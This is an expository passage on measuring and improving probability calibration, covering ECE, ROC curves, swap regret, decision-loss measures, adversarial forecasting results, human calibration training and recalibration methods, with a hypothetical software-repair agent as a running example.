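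The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures discrimination. For each possible cut-off, it plots the share of successes that the agent rated above the cut-off against the same share for failures. With a cut-off of 0.5, those shares are 75% and 33% for the repair agent. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The repair agent's area is 0.71, while an agent that always states the base rate gets 0.5. Park and colleagues' results for customer-service agents are also areas under ROC curves.

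The area depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the agent had stated 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the area would still be 0.71, but the probabilities would be useless for decisions. An owner who checks only ECE or only the area can therefore miss a serious fault.

### How bins mislead

Errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose an agent states 0.82 for 50 fixes, of which 49 work, and 0.98 for another 50, of which 41 work. In a bin from 0.8 to 1.0, the average probability and the success rate are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. Yet the stated probability for each group is 16 points away from its success rate, and the agent gave the higher probability to the group that succeeded less often.

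Chance has the opposite effect and raises ECE, because ECE counts every gap as positive. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent makes 100 forecasts, ten in each of ten bins. If it gives ten fixes a 0.45 probability of success, the share that succeed will typically differ from 0.45 by about 13 points. Averaged over all ten bins, the agent's expected ECE is about 0.10, the same as the overconfident repair agent's. With 10,000 forecasts, it would be about 0.01. A reported ECE therefore means little without the number of forecasts and the number of bins.

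More bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer forecasts in each, which increases the error from chance. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measures this trade-off by simulating forecasters whose true calibration curve is known. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives limits on the bias and, from them, the number of bins that makes it smallest. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction to the forecasts on one set of data and measures how much it helps on another. A correction that only fits noise will not help on new data, so this method avoids the upward bias, but a poor correction makes the error look too small.

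ECE also depends on where the bins are placed. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, all of them dry, and 49.99% on the other half, all of them wet. If each distinct forecast has its own bin, ECE is about 0.50, but a single bin from 45% to 55% would make it zero. Smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts almost alike, is about 0.0001, because both forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of a calibrated 50%. The large ECE still reflects a real problem, because someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% would be wrong every day. Exact calibration is the condition under which no decision-maker has swap regret, the loss she could have avoided by consistently replacing one choice with another.

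Calibration also depends on which cases count as alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* explains. Suppose the agent gives each of 100 fixes a 0.7 probability of working, and 70 work. Half the fixes were for timing faults, and 25 of those worked, compared with 45 of the other 50. The agent's probability was therefore 20 points too high for timing faults and 20 points too low for the other jobs. The owner sees this only if she checks each kind of job separately, which leaves her with smaller samples.

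### How many results it takes to tell 90% from 80%

Suppose the agent gives each job in a run a 0.9 probability of success, and the owner suspects the true rate is 80%. Ten results are too few to tell the two rates apart, because an agent with a true rate of 80% gets nine or ten successes out of ten 38% of the time.

She can work out how many results she needs from the spread of the observed frequency. Over n independent jobs, its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/n) = 0.3/√n if the true rate is 90% and √(0.8 × 0.2/n) = 0.4/√n if it is 80%. She picks a cut-off between the two rates and accepts the agent's 0.9 if the frequency is above it. For a 5% chance of error either way, the cut-off must lie 1.645 standard deviations below 0.9 and 1.645 above 0.8. The two distances have to fit into the gap of 0.1, so

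1.645 × (0.3 + 0.4)/√n = 0.1

and n is about 133. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 470, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

These results apply only to forecasts of 0.9. An agent that spreads its forecasts evenly over ten levels would need about 1,300 jobs before the owner could run this test at any one level. The jobs must also be independent. Fifty repairs to the same faulty library may succeed or fail together, in which case they provide little more evidence than one repair would.

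Evidence that distinguishes a 90% success rate from an 80% one accumulates slowly under Bayes' rule. Each success is only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely under the 90% rate, while each failure is twice as likely under the 80% rate, so it takes about six successes to offset one failure.

### What a coherent forecaster expects of itself

Checking calibration takes a lot of data, so some assurance beforehand would help. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian is certain of being calibrated in the long run. Such a forecaster's degrees of belief obey the probability axioms, and it conditionalizes on everything it learns and sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

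The theorem covers any test set in which each job is chosen without looking at its outcome. The set might contain all the jobs the agent put near 0.7, or all the jobs that followed a failure. If the set grows without limit, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to the claim that the difference between the set's average forecast and its success rate will shrink to zero.

This is because a forecaster that gives an outcome a probability of 0.7 expects the outcome, scored 1 or 0, to average 0.7. By its own probabilities, each error (the outcome minus the forecast) therefore averages zero given everything it already knows, so errors on different jobs are uncorrelated. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the mean error over n jobs is at most 1/(4n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Dawid's full proof gives the stronger result that the mean error converges to zero with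 probability 1.

Dawid thought the result damaged the theory of coherence. If only 60% of the events to which a forecaster gave a probability of 0.8 happened, it would seem wise for the forecaster to state 0.6 in such cases. But a coherent forecaster had already taken its whole record into account when it arrived at 0.8, so it has no further correction to make and must attribute the mismatch to bad luck, however long the record grows. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat its own probabilities as tentatively as those of an outside system, and replace them if they keep failing, even though this is incoherent.

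The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, accepted the theorem but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. A fully coherent forecaster would have to list in advance everything it might ever learn and decide how it would respond to each item, which no person can do. He added that no finite run of results contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. His first point seems right, and it removes most of the difficulty for software, because the repair agent's 0.8 does not come from a complete set of beliefs about every future bug report. Dawid saw no dilemma for a constructed statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because its users never regarded it as infallible and can correct it when it goes wrong.

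### Forecasting against an adversary

A forecaster can be confident that it is calibrated and be wrong. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no coherent forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. In the proof, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast is 50% or less, the true chance is 50 percentage points higher, so a forecast of 30% means a true chance of 80%. When the forecast is above 50%, the true chance is lower than the forecast. Among days with the same forecast, the long-run frequency of rain therefore differs from the forecast.

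Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, gives a simpler version in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high. The argument applies to any deterministic forecaster, meaning one that uses a fixed rule to compute its forecast from the past record. Belot also proves that any such forecaster is calibrated only on a set of sequences that is rare in a topological sense. After any past record, a long enough stretch of this weather will make the forecaster miscalibrated again.

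Rarity in this sense is different from low probability, and the forecaster still assigns the bad sequences probability zero. Ordinary software faults don't depend on the agent's forecasts, as the weather does in Oakes's example, so the repair agent's owner has little reason to worry about this problem. She would have more reason to worry if a client saw the agent's probabilities and sent it the hardest jobs whenever it sounded confident.

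The argument doesn't apply to a forecaster who can randomize. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that such a forecaster can get arbitrarily close to calibration on any sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary who knows the past and the forecaster's method picks each outcome. The adversary must choose before the random draw, because otherwise the outcome could depend on the forecast, as the snow does in Belot's example.

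*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short game-theoretic proof that some forecasting strategy is nearly calibrated against every adversary. A forecaster who knew the adversary's strategy could work out the true probability each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest point on a grid. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if two players in a finite game can randomize, whatever one can secure by replying to each known strategy, it can also secure with a single strategy chosen in advance. The forecaster can therefore be nearly calibrated without knowing the adversary's strategy. Hart reports that several journals had rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the ground that the result could not be true.

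Foster and Hart's 2021 paper supplies the strategy, which the minimax proof does not. For each probability it uses, the forecaster tracks a gap, which is the number of successes so far minus the number that probability implied. Suppose the repair agent has had 3 successes too many at 0.6, so those forecasts have been too low, and 1 too few at 0.7, so those have been too high. It now states 0.6 with probability one-quarter and 0.7 with probability three-quarters, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the gaps. If the fix works, the gap grows if the agent stated 0.6 and shrinks if it stated 0.7. If the fix fails, the reverse happens. With these weights, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not the fix works. The agent can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring probabilities, because a forecast of 0 can never have too few successes, nor a forecast of 1 too many.

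The guarantee takes effect slowly. Hart's proof requires N³ forecasts for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, which means 1,000 forecasts for an error of 10 percentage points and a million for 1 point. In this classical bound, total error over T forecasts grows as T^(2/3). *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) reduces the exponent to about 0.6629, the first explicit figure below two-thirds. Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound for a million forecasts by about 5%, so the improvement is mainly of theoretical interest.

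The procedure also uses no information about the job. It can calibrate an agent that knows nothing about software, so a good calibration score doesn't prove expertise. Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that experts should be judged by the Brier score instead. They also show how to gain calibration without losing expertise. When the agent's original forecast is 0.8, it instead states how often its earlier original forecasts of 0.8 came true. This correction, which a coherent Bayesian cannot make, lowers the long-run Brier score on any sequence by the original forecasts' calibration score.

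Randomizing gives an agent little protection when its forecasts are public, because others can react to the number drawn. In a 2021 paper, Foster and Hart proposed continuous calibration, a weaker standard that pools nearby forecasts such as 69.9% and 70%. A deterministic procedure can meet this standard on any sequence of outcomes, even if everyone sees each forecast before the outcome.

### Logical induction

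All these results concern events the forecaster will observe later. The repair agent can also be unsure of things that already follow from the code it has, even though the probability axioms require certainty about them.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for this case in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat an agent's probabilities for mathematical statements as prices in a market, where a ticket pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This standard is related to the Dutch book argument, but the bookmakers, like the agent, have limited computing power. The paper gives an algorithm that meets the standard.

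The algorithm is calibrated because traders cannot exploit its prices. If it kept giving 0.8 to statements from some easily generated list and only 60% of them proved true, a trader could profit without limit by selling tickets on every statement, so the prices must eventually change. If the algorithm learns the answers on a regular schedule, its average error on such a list tends to zero. For instance, it will come to give a probability of about 0.1 to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, long before it can compute the digit, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

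The standard can be met even for a mathematical version of Belot's snow, a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. The price converges to 50 cents. Traders' strategies must vary continuously with the price, so no trader can exploit which side of 50 cents the price falls on, much as continuous calibration treats 69.9% and 70% as practically the same.

These guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long the algorithm may stay miscalibrated. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on real problems. The axioms of probability alone do not allow for finite computing power, but the algorithm shows that a reasoner with this limitation can, in principle, have calibrated uncertainty about mathematics.

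## What miscalibration costs in decisions

A wrong probability lowers an agent's payoff only when it changes a choice. Suppose the repair agent gives every job a 0.9 probability of success, but only 70% of its fixes work. At λ = 4 it expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 per job, so it takes each job and loses an average of 0.5, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. At λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so the agent should take the job at either probability. It gains 0.4 per job instead of the 0.8 it expected, but it would gain less by declining. At λ = 19 the threshold is 0.95, so it should decline at either probability. The error lowers the payoff only when the threshold is between 0.7 and 0.9, which means a λ between about 2.3 and 9.

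When the threshold t lies between the stated probability and the true success rate q, the loss per job is (1 + λ) × |q − t|, which is at most 1 + λ times the gap between the stated probability and q. So if each stated probability has its own bin, the average loss over many jobs is at most (1 + λ) × ECE. At λ = 4, each percentage point of ECE raises this limit by 0.05 per job.

Underconfidence can do just as much harm. At λ = 4, an agent that states 0.7 but would succeed 90% of the time declines jobs worth 0.5 each on average. Its owner is less likely to notice, because a declined job produces no result.

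### Two agents with the same ECE

Suppose half the jobs are easy, with an 80% success rate, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate. A hedging agent gives every job a probability near 50%. A lenient agent estimates the easy jobs correctly but is far too optimistic about the hard ones.

| | Stated for easy jobs | Stated for hard jobs | ECE | Loss per job at λ = 1 | Loss per job at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
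| Hedging agent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lenient agent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

The loss here is what the agent would gain by replacing each stated probability with the true success rate before choosing. At λ = 1 the hedging agent correctly takes the easy jobs and declines the hard ones, so it loses nothing. The lenient agent takes the hard jobs too and loses 0.6 on each. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use the hedging agent's numbers as a rain forecast to show that a large ECE can be harmless to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

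At λ = 2 the threshold is two-thirds and the ranking of the two agents reverses, so which one is better depends on λ. The hedging agent now declines every job, including easy ones worth 0.4 each, while the lenient agent chooses correctly. Both agents rate every easy job above every hard one, so the area under the ROC curve does not distinguish them either.

### Scoring rules as averages over thresholds

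An owner who knows her penalty λ can score an agent by what its choices would have earned on practice jobs. If she doesn't know λ, or has clients with different penalties, she needs to average over the possible values. Every proper scoring rule is such an average, a result statisticians usually credit to a 1989 paper by Mark Schervish.

To compare thresholds fairly, divide the payoffs by 1 + λ. A success then earns 1 − t and a failure costs t, where t is the threshold. An agent that states r takes the job at every threshold up to r and declines it at every higher one. Compared with an agent that knew the outcome, it loses t at each threshold up to r if the fix fails. If the fix works, it misses out on 1 − t at each threshold above r. Adding up these losses over all thresholds gives

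fix fails: ∫₀ʳ t dt = r² / 2

fix works: ∫ᵣ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − r)² / 2

These losses are half the Brier penalties, so the Brier score is twice the average loss when all thresholds from 0 to 1 count equally.

The logarithmic score gives the threshold t a weight of 1 / (t(1 − t)), which turns the two integrals into the logarithmic penalties −ln(1 − r) and −ln r. This weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, whereas the Brier score's weight is 2 everywhere. In terms of λ, the logarithmic score gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100. The Brier score puts half its weight on values of λ below 1 and only a tenth on values above 9. An owner whose clients' penalties run from 1 to 1,000 should therefore prefer the logarithmic score.

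In Hu and Wu's general formula, the weight at t is the absolute value of the second derivative of the score that a forecaster expects when it honestly reports t. For the Brier score, the expected penalty is t(1 − t), so the weight is 2 at every t.

Murphy's reliability term is twice the loss that recalibrating would remove, averaged over evenly weighted thresholds. Hu and Wu prove that ECE does not equal the loss from miscalibration under any proper score, so it has no such interpretation.

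### Calibration and swap regret

After a year of jobs, the owner might ask whether she would have earned more if the agent had declined every job it took, or taken every job it declined. Swap regret is the average gain from the best consistent replacement of this kind. For acts a₁, …, a_T and outcomes y₁, …, y_T, it is

swap regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [U(σ(aₜ), yₜ) − U(aₜ, yₜ)]

where σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each act. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, contrast it with external regret, the gain from replacing all the choices with a single fixed act.

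The central theorem is that probabilities are perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision-maker who trusts them has swap regret, whatever her available acts and utilities. Trusting a probability here means choosing the act that would have the highest expected utility if the probability were correct. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) credit the theorem to work by Foster and Vohra in 1997.

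One direction follows from sorting the jobs by stated probability. If the probabilities are calibrated, a share p of the fixes worked on the jobs with stated probability p. Suppose the decision-maker chose act a on those jobs because it has the highest expected utility when a share p of fixes work. Then no other act would have earned more on them. The same holds at every other probability that led her to choose a, so replacing a with another act can't raise her total.

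Conversely, if the probabilities are not calibrated, some decision-maker who trusts them has swap regret. Suppose fixes given probability p work with a different frequency q. A decision-maker names a number a and receives 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if the fix works and 0 if it fails. If she trusts the forecast, she names p. Naming q instead would have gained her (p − q)² per job on average, so she has swap regret.

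The second argument needs a decision-maker with many possible acts, because yes-or-no choices may not reveal miscalibration. The earlier forecaster, who states 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one, is miscalibrated, but someone who uses those forecasts to decide whether to carry an umbrella has no swap regret at any threshold. If she carries it when the forecast is above 50%, she is right every day. With a threshold of 20% she always carries it, and never carrying it would be worse because half the days are wet.

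She could still do better at the 20% threshold by leaving the umbrella at home whenever the forecast is 25%. Swap regret doesn't count this gain because the replacement rule must treat all her umbrella days alike. Similarly, the lenient agent at λ = 1 takes every job and breaks even, so it would gain nothing by declining them all, but declining only the jobs it gave a probability of 0.6 would gain 0.3 a job on average. The difference disappears when the theorem covers every possible decision, because some decision-makers have a separate act for each probability.

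An owner with one fixed decision needs much less than full calibration. The forecasts only have to be right on average over the cases that lead to each act, a fact that Roth and Shi build on. At λ = 4, the agent accepts only jobs to which it gives at least a 0.8 probability of success. If the average stated probability of the accepted jobs matches their success rate, that rate is at least 0.8, and declining them all would not have helped. A corresponding check covers the declined jobs. The owner therefore has to estimate two averages, while a reliability diagram might require ten.

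*Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) shows that the same averages also make a policy's total utility predictable, which lets the agent budget. If each success earns 1 and each failure loses 4, an agent that accepts 100 jobs whose probabilities add up to 85 can expect 85 successes and total earnings of 85 − 15 × 4 = 25.

### U-calibration

A forecaster who publishes probabilities for strangers does not know their utilities, and a good score on one rule does not ensure that the forecasts serve all of them well. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half the events happen and a forecaster states only 0 or 1, correctly 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. But someone who should bet on an event whenever its probability exceeds 10% earns 0.3 a round by following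 the forecaster and would earn 0.4 by following the constant 50%. When the forecaster states 0, the event still happens 20% of the time, so she should have bet on it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that under every bounded proper score, some forecasts can score well and still serve some user badly.

U-calibration error measures the worst case directly. It is the most that any user with bounded payoffs would have gained by acting on the base rate every time instead of the forecasts. If it is near zero, every such user does at least about as well by trusting the forecasts as by using the base rate. The hedging agent has zero U-calibration error, but the lenient agent's is positive because at λ = 1.4 it takes every job and loses 0.2 per job, when the base rate of 0.5 would have led it to decline them all.

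Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomized forecasting method whose average shortfall over T forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, even against an adversary. A forecaster that knew the user's utilities in advance could not achieve a faster rate. Hartline and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee an ECE that falls faster than T^(−0.456), which is slower than 1/√T.

However, the base rate is a low standard. The hedging agent meets it, but at λ = 2 the agent declines easy jobs and forgoes 0.2 per job, which recalibration would recover.

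### Calibration Decision Loss

Hu and Wu's Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the most that any decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from recalibrating the forecasts. It equals the largest swap regret among those decision-makers, and it is zero only when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. For wider payoff ranges, the bound grows in proportion to the range. At λ = 4, payoffs run from −4 to 1, a range of 5, so a CDL of 0.01 means the loss from miscalibration is at most 0.05 per job.

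CDL and ECE constrain each other:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

If ECE is 0.1, CDL can therefore be as low as 0.01 or as high as 0.2. Hu and Wu also show that the largest loss from miscalibration in any yes-or-no decision is within a factor of two of CDL. Together, these bounds put CDL between 0.17 and 0.33 for the hedging agent and between 0.33 and 0.40 for the lenient agent, although the two agents have the same ECE.

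CDL can be much smaller than ECE because any one threshold is close to only some of the forecasts. Suppose an agent spreads 10,000 forecasts evenly over 100 probabilities, and each probability is wrong by 0.1, so its ECE is 0.1. At λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an error of 0.1 can change the choice only for forecasts within 0.1 of it, about a fifth of the total. Among those, the success rate is on average no more than 0.05 beyond the threshold, so the loss is at most about 0.2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.02 a job.

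Hu and Wu use this fact to build a forecasting method whose expected CDL shrinks in proportion to (ln T)/√T against any adversary. Roth and Shi had reached a similar rate for swap regret, but their bound grows with the number of acts. That bound was already good enough for an agent with only two acts, taking or declining a job.

The improvement over older methods, whose ECE shrinks like T^(−1/3), holds in the limit but may take many forecasts to appear. If the unstated constants were all 1, (ln T)/√T would drop below T^(−1/3) only after about 24 million forecasts. The actual constants could make that number much larger or smaller.

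### Estimating the loss from a sample

The owner has to judge the agent from a finite list of results, and CDL is useless for this when the forecasts are all different. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds. Almost surely, no two forecasts in a sample are the same, so with hindsight one could replace each forecast with its own outcome. The sample's CDL is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample. They conclude that no measure can both give an upper bound on the losses of everyone who acts on the exact probabilities and approach zero as a calibrated forecaster's sample grows.

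Smooth calibration error avoids the sampling problem, but a low value doesn't directly protect people who act on a sharp threshold, such as the umbrella carrier whom forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99% misled every day. Hartline and colleagues show that adding random noise to the forecasts can repair this. Noise of a few percentage points puts each forecast above 50% about half the time, so she is right on about half the days. Wider noise further reduces the effect of the original error, but it also adds an error about as large as its width. With the best balance between the two, forecasts at a distance of ε from calibration lead to a decision loss proportional to √ε, and Hartline and colleagues prove that no method of correcting the forecasts afterwards can do better in general. A distance of 0.0001 therefore leads to a loss of around 0.01.

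Bairaktari and colleagues instead change how people use the forecasts. Their soft-binned measure randomly rounds each probability up or down to a point on a grid, keeping its average unchanged, and then finds the largest decision loss at any threshold. The grid is finer when the loss is small. The guarantee covers anyone who rounds the forecasts the same way before acting on them.

The table shows how many results each measure needs for its sampling error to fall to about 0.01 when the forecaster is calibrated. The numbers come from the rates Bairaktari and colleagues report, with every unstated constant set to 1, so they are only rough guides.

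| Measure | Whose losses it limits | Results needed |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | Anyone who trusts the exact forecasts | No number is enough |
| Smooth calibration error | Nobody's directly | 10,000 |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | Anyone who blurs the forecasts suitably | 100 million |
| Cutoff calibration error | Anyone, but only for corrections that keep the forecasts in order | 10,000 |
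| Binned ECE | Anyone who rounds to the bins | 1 million |
| Soft-binned CDL | Anyone who rounds to the grid | 2 million |

The soft-binned measure has the best rate among measures that limit every kind of swap regret, but a logarithm in its bound cancels that advantage at this sample size. Its guarantee is also loose because the loss can be up to four times the measured value, so at λ = 4 a measured value of 0.05 rules out only losses above 1 per job.

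The simulations gave mixed results. With samples of 1,000, the soft-binned measure usually varied least between samples. In one setting it averaged 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.006, while binned ECE averaged 0.117 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the soft-binned measure's spread was smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to its average. In a test with forecasts that ran in the wrong direction, ECE tracked the swap regret of one decision closely, and the soft-binned measure tracked it moderately well. The new guarantee does not cover the decision-makers in that test, because they did not round. For now, an owner with a few thousand results loses little by using binned ECE and rounding her agent's probabilities to the same bins.

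### Averages, discrimination and change

All these guarantees concern averages over scored cases. The agent in the earlier example puts every job at 0.7 and is right on average, although it succeeds on only half of the timing faults and 90% of the other jobs. It has no swap regret. At λ = 2 it takes every job and earns an average of 0.1 per job. Declining the timing faults would raise that to 0.35, but a replacement rule based only on the forecast or the act cannot separate them from the other jobs.

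Penalties that vary from job to job cause a similar problem. Höltgen's result requires calibration within each group of cases that have the same utilities. Suppose the agent gives every job a 0.85 probability of success and is right on average, but succeeds on 95% of the jobs with λ = 1 and 75% of those with λ = 4. On the jobs with λ = 4, it expects to gain an average of 0.25 per job but loses an average of 0.25.

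The guarantee also doesn't cover discrimination, since anyone who trusts a constant base-rate forecast has no swap regret. On the mix of easy and hard jobs at λ = 1, an agent that always states the base rate earns nothing on average, whether it takes the jobs or declines them. The hedging agent earns 0.3 per job despite its ECE of 0.2.

Finally, a good record does not carry over to new conditions. Suppose 90% of the jobs to which the agent gave a probability of 0.9 have succeeded, but then a client moves to an unfamiliar programming language and the success rate falls to 70%. At λ = 4, each job now loses 0.5 on average instead of earning 0.5. The owner needs about 39 results to tell 90% from 70%, by the same calculation that gave 133 for telling 90% from 80%, and the agent loses about 20 units while she collects them. Forecasting methods that work against any adversary allow for such changes,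 but their guarantees are averages over the whole run, so 39 bad forecasts can go unnoticed after a thousand good ones.

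## Training people and language models to be calibrated

An overconfident forecaster can become calibrated without learning anything new about the subject. She has to find out how often she is right when she says 80%, then adjust the probabilities she gives to match. Psychologists tried this with people long before anyone tried it with language models, and their results show how quickly such training works and what its limits are.

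### Calibration exercises with feedback

In a calibration exercise, a trainee answers many questions, gives a probability that each answer is right, and then checks how often she was right at each probability. Most trainers use general-knowledge questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants, because they can mark the answers at once. According to *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a trainee might discover after a few hours and hundreds of questions that she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% sure. From then on, she would report 65% whenever she feels that sure.

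*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment cut the training to three sessions and produced the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

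The speed is less surprising given that 200 answers are enough to estimate a trainee's overall success rate to within about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal general overconfidence. But 200 answers are too few to correct each confidence level separately. If she spreads them evenly over six levels, she has about 33 at each, and chance alone moves the success rate at a level by about 8 points.

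Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested a reason why feedback helps. People's feelings of certainty follow the correctness of their answers fairly well, so their miscalibration may come mainly from how they translate those feelings into numbers. Learning a better translation improves a trainee's calibration without adding to her knowledge.

A follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), fits this account. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of their trainees between three months and a year after training and compared them with 12 untrained people and 8 researchers who had studied calibration, including themselves. Everyone answered the same 500 two-choice questions.

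| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Murphy's reliability (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers right when 100% sure | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trainees were better calibrated than the untrained people but no more knowledgeable. The training was unlikely to add to their knowledge, since nobody told them the right answer to any question. The researchers knew that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, but they overcorrected and were all underconfident.

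The last row makes the training look somewhat less successful. Trained and untrained people together got 81% of the easier questions right and 58% of the harder ones. Between the two sets, the trainees' stated probabilities changed by less than a third as much as their own success rates, which was no better than the untrained group. People who barely adjust for difficulty will look calibrated only on a test whose difficulty happens to match their usual confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put that difficulty at about 63% correct answers for the trainees, who had scored 67% in their last round of training. The trainees may have looked calibrated on the retest only because it happened to be about as hard as the questions they had practised on.

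*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) argues that someone who gets no feedback between judgements should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose fifty repairs all depend on one library, and the repair agent thinks the library is equally likely to be sound or broken. It should give each repair a 0.5 probability of working. Either all fifty will work or none will, so its record will look badly calibrated either way, and a trainer who "corrected" the 0.5 would make the agent worse. Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". That goes too far for general-knowledge questions, which are mostly unrelated to one another, but their argument is a good reason to vary the jobs in any training set.

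### Training forecasters in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project taught forecasting methods as well as calibration. Its probability training, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), never took more than an hour. The project warned forecasters about common biases, told them to look for reference classes, and recommended averaging when they had several estimates.

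*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared volunteers randomly chosen for training with untrained volunteers in all four years of the tournament. In the first year, the untrained group had a Brier score of 0.42 and the trained groups 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 2. Halving these figures makes them comparable with the Brier scores given earlier. Probability training improved scores by 10% that year, and a module that taught forecasters to work through scenarios improved them by 11%. Training improved scores by 12% in the second year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth.

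The analysis left out volunteers who attempted 30 questions or fewer. If the training drove away weaker forecasters, part of the gain would come from their absence. But the advantage appeared every year, with new questions each time, and it is large for an hour's work.

Experience alone did much less. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had already competed for a year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers, although everyone could see their own score and rank. A forecaster can see from her score that she did badly, but not whether she was overconfident, looked at the wrong comparison class or had bad luck. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which of the taught principles they had used in each explanation, and those who cited comparison classes had the most accurate forecasts. This is only a correlation, and questions with an obvious comparison class may also be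 easier to forecast.

Chang and colleagues reported that the training improved both calibration and discrimination, whereas Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's feedback had mainly corrected how people translated their confidence into numbers. Shorter training can also help. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested 153 business students on American college football and found that less than half an hour of the more challenging app training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy.

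### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If a software agent is miscalibrated because of how it translates its confidence into probabilities, its owner doesn't need to retrain it. The owner can adjust its output with a formula fitted to past results.

Temperature scaling is the simplest such formula. It divides the log odds of every stated probability by a single number, the temperature T. The owner chooses the T that gives the best logarithmic score on past jobs. If T = 2, the corrected odds are the square root of the stated odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1 and a stated 0.9 becomes 0.75. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, while one below 1 moves them away from 0.5, which is the same operation as extremizing.

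Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can't correct every pattern of errors. In the 100 practice jobs, the repair agent stated 0.8 for fixes that worked 60% of the time and 0.2 for fixes that worked 20% of the time. The best temperature is about 1.64, which turns 0.8 into 0.7 and 0.2 into 0.3. The Brier score falls from 0.22 to 0.21, but ECE stays at 0.10 because the error in the high forecasts falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the error in the low ones rises from 0 to 0.1. Platt scaling can fit both groups because it also adds a constant to the log odds.

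Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never translate into a lower corrected one. It starts from the observed frequency at each level. Wherever a higher level did worse than the one below it, it merges the two and uses their joint frequency. Suppose the agent has 100 new results, 20 at each of five levels:

| Stated probability | Fixes that worked | Frequency | Corrected probability |
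|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

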